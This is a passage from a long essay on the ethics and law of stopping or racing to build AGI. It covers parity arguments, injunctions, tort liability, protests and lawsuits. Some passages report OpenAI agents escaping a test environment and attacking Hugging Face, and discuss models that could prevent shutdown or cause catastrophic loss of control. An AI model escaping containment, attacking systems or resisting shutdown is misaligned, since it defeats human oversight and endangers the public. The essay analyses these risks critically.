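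The point about driving is the problem of paralysis again, and it shows that the complaint against A needs a limit. But using numbers doesn't make anyone a consequentialist. Fletcher's reciprocity test compares the sizes of two risks and ignores how much good either activity does. A woman who refuses to fire a fifty-chamber revolver at a stranger has also considered the odds. She can still refuse if the shot would save two other people, whereas a consequentialist would have to fire.

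Decker also claims that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. This claim itself proves too much, since every murder victim would have died eventually. He would presumably answer that a murderer offers the victim nothing, while AGI might end ageing, and he believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. With that answer, his case would depend on the odds and the size of the benefit, as Bostrom's does, and on a guess about what eight billion people would accept. He also compares building AGI with stopping AI entirely, so his argument counts much more against a permanent ban than against a ten-year halt.

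Paul Christiano raised a more careful version of the objection in a 2023 comment on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*. (A sequel published a few days later, *The benevolence of the butcher*, names him.) Christiano thought the basic argument would also apply to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. He allowed that industrialisation might in some sense have been an act of aggression, but doubted that treating it as one would have done any good. If a rival's new technology counts as a prelude to attack, every country always has a pretext for pre-emptive war.

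Christiano did see differences between AGI and earlier technologies, including speed. Slowing the industrial revolution by a tenth could have delayed its benefits by a lifetime, whereas AI is moving so fast that a modest slowdown would delay its benefits by only months or years. He thought small improvements in governance could easily justify a six-month delay, but that only catastrophic or irreversible harms could justify one of ten years. C's halt lasts ten years, so on his view it is justified only if the risk of extinction is real.

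*The benevolence of the butcher* adds another difference between industrialisation and AGI. A steam engine multiplied what a worker could do but was useless without one, so factory owners needed workers who could read and customers who could afford their goods. Workers could also strike for a larger share. If AGI replaces workers altogether, its owners will no longer need other people to do well. Industrialisation is therefore weak evidence that people who never consented to AGI will end up better off.

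One can also accept the comparison. According to *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, earlier technologies often helped their users at other people's expense. Writing, for example, may have made it easier for the rulers of early Mesopotamia to extract wealth from their subjects. Emissions from coal burned in the industrial revolution still warm the fields of farmers whose ancestors never saw a steam engine. Industrialisation may have wronged some of these people, but it would be absurd to conclude that a foreign power could therefore have justifiably bombed the mills. The comparison thus weakens the strong conclusion much more than it weakens the complaint against A.

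### Where to draw the line

Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so within 160 years driving will kill as many people as A's system does on average. So expected deaths can't be the only difference between them. Driving also stays within four other limits. One driver can kill at most a few dozen people (size), and only near the roads he uses (spread). A town can close a street to traffic (reversibility), and its residents can campaign for that or sue a careless driver (opportunity to object). A's system exceeds the first three limits, and people have little chance to object to it.

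Flu is a harder case, because an infection can spread around the world and nobody can undo it. One person with ordinary flu will probably do little harm. But if a man boarded a crowded plane knowing he had a new virus that killed half the people it infected, almost everyone would say he had wronged the other passengers. Most would also let health authorities quarantine him by force. So the limits can explain why exposing others to ordinary flu is tolerable without excusing the man on the plane.

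*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), recommends similar limits on the basis of the ethics of medical experiments, which counts against the suspicion that the limits were drawn to exclude AGI. Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because nobody can predict all its effects, and he favours introducing it in small steps while watching for trouble. Like Häggström, he rejects individual informed consent because it would give everyone a veto. He had no special interest in doomsday scenarios, and complained that those such as tiny robots consuming all matter on Earth distract regulators from likelier problems.

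*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* adds that if introducing a technology is a real experiment, it should be possible in principle to stop it. That suggests a single reason for all the limits: people often misjudge new technologies and need to be able to correct their mistakes. This reason applies beyond AGI, and it also counts against C, whose war could kill 100 million people who had no chance to object. Exactly where to set each limit is still a matter of judgment.

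A could reply that it is doing what van de Poel recommends, by releasing slightly stronger models one at a time and monitoring each. That is a fair defence of today's models, but it fails once a model can prevent people from switching it off, because nobody could then end the experiment.

With these limits, the parity argument no longer implies that the motorist acts wrongly. The claim is now that A and C both impose grave, widespread risks that people can't escape or undo.

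### An engineer and an economist

The parity argument might also permit too many people to use force. Suppose an engineer sincerely believes there is a 50% chance that A's system will kill everyone, an economist sincerely puts the chance at 0.01%, and both accept the rest of the example.

The engineer estimates that C's halt would save 2 billion expected lives and lose 11 million, so he would support it even if it were certain to start a war that killed 1.9 billion people. The economist estimates that it would save 400,000 lives and lose 21 million. If a sincere belief that millions will die is enough to justify force, the engineer may attack A's laboratories and the economist may attack the engineer. Someone who believes vaccines are poisoning the population could claim the same permission to attack a vaccine factory.

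Yudkowsky gives a partial answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written partly in reply to critics who think that believing AI threatens extinction must license violence. He compares someone who attacks an AI company to a parent who kills puppies because a child may be dying of cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Attacking one company wouldn't stop AI either, since other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that such attacks would raise the risk, because safety advocates can compete with states and corporations in argument but would quickly lose a physical fight.

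These are good reasons for the engineer not to act on his 50% estimate. They don't apply to C, which by assumption can stop both developers. With an actor that powerful, somebody has to decide whose estimate of the risk it should act on.

If the estimates are averaged, the verdict on the halt can depend on the method of averaging and on a tenfold change in one participant's estimate. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.01% is about 25%, at which the halt saves a net 984 million lives. Statisticians often prefer the geometric mean for numbers that differ this much. Here that is the square root of their product, 0.7%, at which the halt saves a net 7 million lives. If the economist had said 0.001% instead, the geometric mean would be 0.2%, and the halt would lose a net 12 million lives.

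Another possibility is to hold each developer to its own risk estimate. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, the writer Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which Hubinger made alongside his estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger was giving a personal view, but a company whose leaders shared it could hardly complain if others acted on the same figure. However, developers would benefit under this rule from being complacent or from refusing to give an estimate, as Altman has. A developer's low estimate is therefore never a reason to let it continue, though a high one can be a reason to stop it.

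*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on AGI's proponents, who would have to show that the risks are manageable. Applied evenly, the rule would require anyone who creates a grave new danger to convince others that it is acceptable. A couldn't build based on the economist's 0.01% estimate alone, and C couldn't risk a war based on the engineer's 50% estimate alone. The rule favours the status quo, which is hard on the old patient waiting for medicine. It also requires someone independent to judge whether A or C has met the burden.

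Similarly, if you think your neighbour's gas tank is about to explode, you call an inspector, and you break down his fence yourself only if the danger is immediate and would be obvious to anyone there. The danger from AGI isn't obvious in that way, since informed people's estimates range from almost nothing to well over 50%. This doesn't undermine the weak conclusion, but the strong conclusion can't rest on C's estimate alone. The permission would have to come from a process that other people had reason to trust.

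### The developers' version

Developers can also use the strong conclusion to defend building AGI. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reports an argument that well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much, because their systems could counterbalance those of less well-intentioned ones. If B's racing lowers the moral bar for action against the race, A can describe building its own system as such an action. B can say the same about A, although each has this excuse only because the other is using it. The principle would then justify both in joining the race it was meant to help stop.

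The obvious repair is to excuse only actions that lower the total risk. If A builds, it fails this condition unless its system disables B's or keeps it off the market. C's halt meets the condition if safety researchers do halve the risk in ten years, but that is C's estimate, so others would have to check it. Checking is especially important because many actors may be able to act alone, and the most optimistic of them is the most likely to go ahead.

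### Degrees of unilateral action

If every option is unilateral, the word no longer distinguishes a law that parliament passed after a debate from a decision that one company made in private. International lawyers have had a similar problem with environmental protection. In "What's so bad about unilateral action to protect the environment?" (European Journal of International Law, 2000), Daniel Bodansky argued that countries often can't reach an agreement and must choose between acting alone and doing nothing. This is close to the parity argument, but he also held that national actions can be more or less unilateral, depending on whether they promote a purely national policy or an international norm.

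For AGI, most of what people dislike about unilateral action seems to depend on how many of the people affected the actor has asked, whether those people can contest the decision, and whether anyone can undo it.

Yudkowsky suggests that the number of people asked should depend on how far the harm could reach. A product that endangers only its willing buyers is their business, one that harms bystanders is a matter for a city or country, and one that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a demanding scheme based on AI chips that enforce agreed rules. If several parties had to approve those rules, each could in effect veto AI development, so development would need the consent of all the major stakeholders. The paper calls this arguably justified, given the stakes,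 but predicts that major states would reject a system that could bar them from advanced research indefinitely.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look". People must, it says, know how to challenge a decision, get an impartial reconsideration within a set time, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The paper is about decisions that officials make with the help of AI, but the same test works for decisions about building AI.

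From the least unilateral to the most, the options come out roughly as follows:

| | How many are asked | Can people contest it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The governments that sign, some of them unelected | Mostly through those governments | Yes, by amending or leaving it |
| National moratorium | One country's legislators and, indirectly, its voters | Yes, in that country's courts and elections | Yes, by repealing it |
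| C's forced halt | Nobody outside C | No, if it depends on surprise | The ban, yes, but not a war |
| A's system | Nobody outside A | Only by persuading A or getting a law passed in time | No, if it is deadly |

The deaths of patients during a delay are irreversible, whichever kind of halt causes the delay. The treaty ranks above the moratorium because the danger is global, although Americans could more easily overturn an act of Congress than a treaty.

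The order of the last two rows is less certain. People can lobby against A before it finishes, while they may learn of C's halt only after it has happened. But nobody would be left to contest anything after an extinction, so the fact that A's worst outcome can't be undone probably matters more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares ways of organising an AGI project, also finds serious problems of legitimacy when a company takes decisions that could affect all of humanity, and suggests that changes this profound may require democratic consent. But if C kept its power over every other developer for good, its halt would be no easier to undo than A's project, and C might belong at the bottom.

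C wouldn't move up the table merely by being a government. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that lawful force and state force are different things. In the English Civil War, the reader argued, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. By the same reasoning, a president who secretly ordered the sabotage of a foreign laboratory would rank the same as any other saboteur.

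The scale measures how a decision is made, not whether it is wise. A treaty between governments to build AGI together would rank as high as a treaty to stop, and A's project would move up if legislatures in many countries debated and approved it. So the scale isn't biased against building AGI. The parity between A and C roughly holds on it, but both rank below a treaty or a moratorium.

The weak conclusion is still correct on this account, because being unilateral never rules out an action by itself. But if two actions would achieve about as much, the more unilateral one needs the stronger justification. C would therefore have to show that a treaty or a moratorium would come too late or wouldn't work, and its unsupported claim about that would carry no more weight than its unsupported claim about the risk.

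## What the law offers people exposed to a catastrophic risk

Only governments can make treaties or pass moratoriums, but a member of the public can sue. Suppose the farmer who keeps chickens and uses no AI lives in California and asks a judge to stop A, or at least make it pay for the danger it creates.

### Getting into court

US federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs with standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. A plaintiff must show that she faces a real injury, that the defendant is causing it, and that a ruling in her favour would probably remedy it. The dispute must also be ripe, which means far enough along for a judge to decide it without guessing.

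Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several US agencies in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on appeal in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). The Ninth Circuit found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. It held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury, that the US government was only an observer at CERN and didn't control the collider, and that a ruling would not help the plaintiffs because nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Neither court decided whether the collider was dangerous, and the appeal decision isn't binding precedent.

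The farmer's case is stronger because A is an American company that she can sue directly, and its own staff say the danger is real. Federal courts have also let people sue over risks much smaller than 2%. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably get skin cancer as a result. The risk to each person from A's system is more than 2,000 times as large. But that court could rely on an expert estimate, whereas estimates of the risk from AGI range from almost zero to more than 50%.

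The farmer may have a personal stake even though everyone alive faces the same danger. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete injury can give someone standing even if many other people share it. This weakens objections like the one the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) raised against Wagner in a brief for a group of physicists, where it argued that his claim contained no injury particular to him.

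Redress is harder to show. If company A stops and company B builds the same system a year later, a ruling against A has not made the farmer any safer. She would have to sue both, and if B were a Chinese company, no American judge could stop it. A's argument that someone else will build the system may therefore work as a defence in court, though it is a poor moral excuse.

Forty people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas, along with an environmental group and a trade union council, challenged the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that limited what the industry would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Government experts had put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, and *Accidents and Bookies*, in Environmental Law Reporter, remarked that this seemed to make a challenge difficult. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held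 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env. Study Group* (1978) that the neighbours had standing to sue.

The neighbours were allowed to sue because of smaller harms that were sure to happen. The plants would warm two nearby lakes and release a little radiation in normal use, and without the limit on liability the company probably wouldn't have built them. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether the risk of a meltdown would have been enough on its own. People who live beside a noisy data centre could try the same approach, but the farmer lives nowhere near one. The neighbours asked only for a declaration that the limit was unconstitutional, not for the plants to be closed, and the Court upheld the limit.

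### What an injunction would take

The farmer needs an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before A finishes its system. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff who wants a federal court to grant one before trial must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

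In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) applies this kind of test to the collider. He points out that an injunction would have idled thousands of workers at CERN, while the harm on the other side was the destruction of the Earth. Even after an enormous discount for improbability, the second harm far outweighs the first, so a judge who looked only at the stakes would have to stop any project that someone could tell a frightening enough story about.

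The judge can't easily avoid this by working out whether the story is true, because a hearing might come ten days after the lawsuit begins, which is too soon for a judge to learn particle physics. Johnson proposes that judges look instead at the people and institutions behind the safety assessment, and ask how well established the theory is, whether the researchers have made mistakes before, and whether the assessors stand to gain from the project. These questions would help the farmer, since A has no well-tested theory to rely on and its managers would profit from building the system.

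But *Winter* is a serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court held that harm must be likely, not merely possible, and a 2% chance of death isn't likely. Under a literal reading, a judge could stop a factory with a 60% chance of poisoning one well but not a system with a 2% chance of killing everyone. The farmer could borrow Finkelstein's argument that a risk is itself a harm, which would make her harm certain, but the judge would then have to take a side in an unsettled philosophical dispute.

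She might also have to put up money, because federal rules generally require a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. Judges can set a nominal sum, but a year's delay could cost an AI company billions of dollars. The public interest also includes the old patient waiting for A's medicines.

### California's suit against OpenAI

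Public officials can avoid some of these problems. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or safe roads. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures her in some special way. Extinction would injure everyone alike, so the farmer's suit would probably fail, but the state's attorney general doesn't need to show a special injury.

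On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta used this power against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the swarm of agents that escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

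The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Bonta is asking the court to make the company change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, and pay penalties, but not to stop AGI development. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant $200,000. The total could be far larger if the judge instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

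Judges disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. A California appeals court held in 2017 that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes, and the companies eventually paid $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing. Both cases were about products that had already hurt people. Bonta can point to a real cyberattack, but it is unclear whether a court will treat future danger from more powerful models as part of the same nuisance.

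Other suits are further from the farmer's complaint. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), but its case is about harm to ChatGPT's users. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused its leaders of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

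### Paying afterwards

If nobody can stop A, the threat of damages might still make it careful. Courts impose strict liability, which applies even to those who weren't careless, for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about how this law applies to AI catastrophe, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and argues that building the most advanced AI belongs with them.

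The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Its six factors are the degree of risk, the size of the likely harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. A does badly on the first three. It would argue that AI is now as common as cars, though only a few companies build the most powerful systems. It would also stress the medicines, and a judge who thought they would save millions of lives might find for A. The test therefore weighs benefits, which Fletcher's reciprocity test leaves out.

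Strict liability would help people whom AI injures in ordinary ways, but it does little about the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and courts value a life at $10 million. Damages for an accident that kills 10,000 people would bankrupt the company. It would pay in full for smaller accidents, but it has no financial reason to care whether an accident kills 10,000 people or 10 million, and nobody would be left to sue if one killed everyone.

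### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting punitive damages before a catastrophe, to "pull forward" harm that nobody could pay for later. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been much worse, the developer would pay for both the accident and the disaster it risked.

Suppose releasing a system carries a 10% chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage, and a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss from it is $10 million. Ordinary law doesn't make the company pay for that expected loss, because the company could never pay $10 trillion after a disaster. Under Weil's scheme, a court hearing a case about the near miss would add $100 million in punitive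 damages, which is the $10 million divided by the 10% chance of a near miss, so that on average the company pays for both dangers.

Now suppose that a $6 million fix would halve both risks, while a $4 million patch would prevent the near miss but leave the disaster just as likely. The company's average costs would be:

| | No change | $6 million fix | $4 million patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 million |
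| Cost under ordinary damages | $5 million | $8.5 million | $4 million |
| Cost with Weil's punitive damages | $15 million | $13.5 million | $4 million |

If the patch isn't available, the fix is worth paying for under Weil's scheme but not under ordinary damages. But if the patch is available, the company will choose it under either rule, preventing the small accident that would have warned the public. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might suppress warnings in this way. He answers that the extra damages should be heaviest for accidents that a company can prevent only by reducing the larger danger as well. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to judge how an accident that happened relates to one that didn't.

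American law would have to change before courts could do this routinely. According to the post, current law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has held that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss, and in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's scheme would make companies pay for the risk they imposed on people outside the lawsuit who were never hurt.

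It also breaks down for a risk as large as A's. A 2% chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected loss of $1,600 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year, and A couldn't pay that after a near miss. Weil's current proposal, according to Harvard College (2026), also requires developers to carry liability insurance that rises with their models' dangerous capabilities. No insurer could cover A, so compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on developers like A, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted that.

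In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against three scholars who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. His case is strongest for developers who pose moderate risks and have the money to pay for the harm. Liability affects extinction risk only if someone calculates that risk in advance, which is much the same work a regulator would do.

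### The nuclear bargain

Congress has dealt with uninsurable disasters before. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect the public and encourage private companies to build nuclear plants. At the time of *Duke Power*, the Act capped the total payout for one accident at $560 million. According to the opinion reproduced by Leagle, $140 million would come from private insurance, $315 million from the operators of all 63 working plants, and $105 million from the government. The Act required operators to give up their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims wouldn't need to prove negligence.

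The pool has since grown to about $16 billion. AI law could copy two of its features. Victims can collect without a long fight over blame, and each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety because it must help pay for their accidents. But the Act also relieves the industry of liability for any loss above the limit, and if A's system killed everyone, $16 billion would come to about $2 a person.

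Nuclear operators also need a licence before they switch on a reactor. Limiting AI companies' liability without requiring a licence would give them the subsidy that nuclear operators receive without the supervision.

### Criminal law

In many American states, Smith's roulette player could go to prison even if the chamber was empty, because recklessly endangering people is a crime. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have followed, defines the offence as recklessly doing something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

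On paper, the offence of reckless endangerment fits A fairly well. A developer who has said publicly that its work might kill everyone can hardly deny being aware of the risk. Yet no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company for trying to build AGI, probably for several reasons. California, where most of the leading American companies have their headquarters, has no general offence of this kind. Elsewhere, a prosecutor would have to convince every juror beyond reasonable doubt that the danger is real, even though experts disagree about it. The defence would argue that the medicines justify the risk, and that the developer's conduct can't be a gross departure from normal behaviour when the federal government encourages it.

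Florida's criminal investigation is much more conventional. It concerns whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026). Investigators have victims and a gunman, which they wouldn't have in a case about a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### What governments owe

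Instead of suing A, the farmer could sue her government for failing to protect her. Climate campaigners have done this with some success. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, on the ground that climate change threatens the rights to life and to family life under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, holding that Switzerland had violated the convention by doing too little about climate change. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies.

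These rulings help the farmer because the judges rejected the climate version of the argument that someone else will build AGI anyway. The Dutch government argued that its emissions were too small a share of the world's to matter, and the court answered that each country must do its part. A court that took the same view of AI could hold the US responsible for American developers even if China kept building AGI.

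The climate cases are of limited help to someone exposed to risk from AGI. Governments had accepted the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and signed treaties on emissions, so the Dutch judges could base the 25% emissions cut they ordered on figures the state itself had endorsed. Governments have agreed on no comparable figure for AGI. The European Court of Human Rights also rejected the claims of the four individual women who sued alongside the association, because they hadn't shown that they were personally affected severely enough. The United States isn't a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the International Court of Justice's climate opinion is only advisory.

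A German woman tried this approach against the collider, asking that her government use its position in CERN to stop the experiments. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint in 2010. It held that she needed a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, and that general mistrust of physics was not enough. The farmer could meet that requirement more easily, because many of the people who build AI have published such accounts. Even if the farmer won, a judge would probably order the government to make a plan and leave its contents to politicians.

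### Laws written for AI

The AI laws that developers must follow rely almost entirely on officials to enforce them:

| | Who enforces it | The strongest measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Withdrawing a model from the EU market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
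| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Commission's power over general-purpose models, which it has had since August 2026, is the closest thing to an injunction. The Commission can keep A's system from European customers, but it can't stop A from training the system in California and using it there. A system that escapes control could kill Europeans even if it were never sold in Europe.

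SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to be honest about those risks but doesn't require a particular level of safety. The farmer can't sue under it, although employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can. The heading of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The New York legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated to replace that ban with rules closer to California's. The ban would have been the provision most useful to the farmer, though only an official could have enforced it.

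### The protesters' defence

Some people have broken the law to stop AI companies and then asked juries to excuse them. On 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could protest a few feet away on the pavement, but they refused to move. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, became the first member to stand trial in the city.

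When a Stop AI activist stood trial after blockading OpenAI's headquarters, her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that she also subpoenaed Altman to give evidence about the danger, but a judge quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury still convicted her of four misdemeanours in June 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that the judge then dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns, according to her lawyer. He sentenced her to 14 days, and she was due to serve seven.

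The verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought AI was safe. In California, a defendant who claims necessity must have acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one she prevented, and reasonably believed that her act was necessary. Kaufmyn could have protested on the pavement or lobbied the city, as she now plans to do. Chaining one door for a few hours doesn't make extinction less likely, even if the risk is 50%. American courts have rejected necessity defences from anti-war and climate protesters on similar grounds, though some judges have let juries hear them. In 2008, an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted a power station's chimney and argued that they were protecting property from climate change.

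The necessity defence comes closest to the strong conclusion, since it lets someone else's dangerous conduct excuse an act that would otherwise be a crime. C's halt would be effective, unlike the blockade, but C would have trouble meeting the other conditions. A legislature could still act during the years it takes to build A's system, so C would have to prove that it wouldn't. Traditionally, necessity is no defence to murder. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they argued that all of them would otherwise have died.

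### Suing over a slowdown

Consumers have found it easier to identify an injury when their complaint is that AI might arrive too slowly. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money.

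The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. The companies could answer that their chief executives' praise for one another's essays isn't an agreement.

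If the companies do make such an agreement, it may violate antitrust law despite its good purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress could decide that safety justified limiting competition, but the engineers couldn't. Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them.

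If A and B agreed to stop, neither could use the other as an excuse to continue, and no force would be needed. But a subscriber who lost out on a faster chatbot could sue over a familiar kind of economic injury, while the farmer would still be arguing about whether a 2% chance of death counts as an injury. Congress could protect the agreement with a narrow exemption from antitrust law, or make it unnecessary by setting the limits itself.

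## What follows for action to stop AGI development

If Congress neither protects an agreement between A and B nor sets limits itself, C may say that it has to act in Congress's place. C may add that the racers' own conduct makes this easier to justify. This is the strong conclusion of the parity argument, and three arguments could support it.

The levelling argument is that racing and halting both lack the consent of the people they affect, so lack of consent is no special objection to C. The liability argument is that A and B have lost some of their own protection by endangering everyone else. The rescue argument is that if the people in danger may defend themselves against A, someone stronger may do it for them.

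Levelling can't lower the bar by itself, because it is only the weak conclusion, which leaves every other objection to C's halt standing.

In *Defensive Liability*, Burri (2021) gives the example of a serial killer trying to strangle you. Neither you nor a stranger who comes to your aid wrongs him by fighting him off, and nobody owes him compensation for his injuries. But the stranger's permission comes from yours and has the same limits. If the farmer may not save herself from A by starting a war that kills her neighbours, C may not start one on her behalf. Some of the people C wants to rescue would also refuse its help. The old patient is in as much danger from A's system as anyone, but she would rather take the risk than wait ten years for her medicine.

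Both the farmer's right to fight back and C's right to help her depend on whether A has lost its right to be left alone.

### When a person loses protection against harm

A person is liable to defensive harm if she has lost, through her own conduct, the right not to be harmed in order to avert a threat. Jeff McMahan's responsibility account sets a fairly low threshold for liability because it doesn't require fault. A person becomes liable if she chooses to do something that she could foresee might endanger others, and it then threatens them with objectively unjustified harm, meaning harm that the reasons would count against if she knew all the facts.

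In McMahan's example, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who can save himself only by throwing a grenade at it. McMahan holds that the pedestrian may throw it, because the driver chose an activity that she knew could kill people. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, contrasts her with a man who flips a light switch at home and, through an extraordinary coincidence, is about to kill his neighbour with a flash of lightning. The man isn't liable to defensive harm, because he couldn't have foreseen this.

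Burri points out that this contrast is harder to draw than it looks. The careful driver would be as surprised as the man at the switch to learn that she was about to kill someone, and an imaginative enough person could have thought of either accident. Burri therefore asks whether the activity comes with duties of care. Drivers must train, watch their speed and stay sober, while nobody has to take precautions before turning on a light. Building AGI clearly comes with such duties, and its developers can't claim that harm would surprise them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

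However, McMahan's account also requires that the activity actually threaten unjustified harm. A's system has a 98% chance of being safe, and if it is safe, A threatens nobody and has not lost any protection. C would then be like the resident in an example from Bazargan's *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (2016), who shoots a woman at the door, believing she is a serial killer loose in the town, when she is the killer's innocent twin. The resident at least had strong evidence that the woman was the killer, whereas C would expect to be wrong 49 times out of 50. On the responsibility account, C could even become liable itself.

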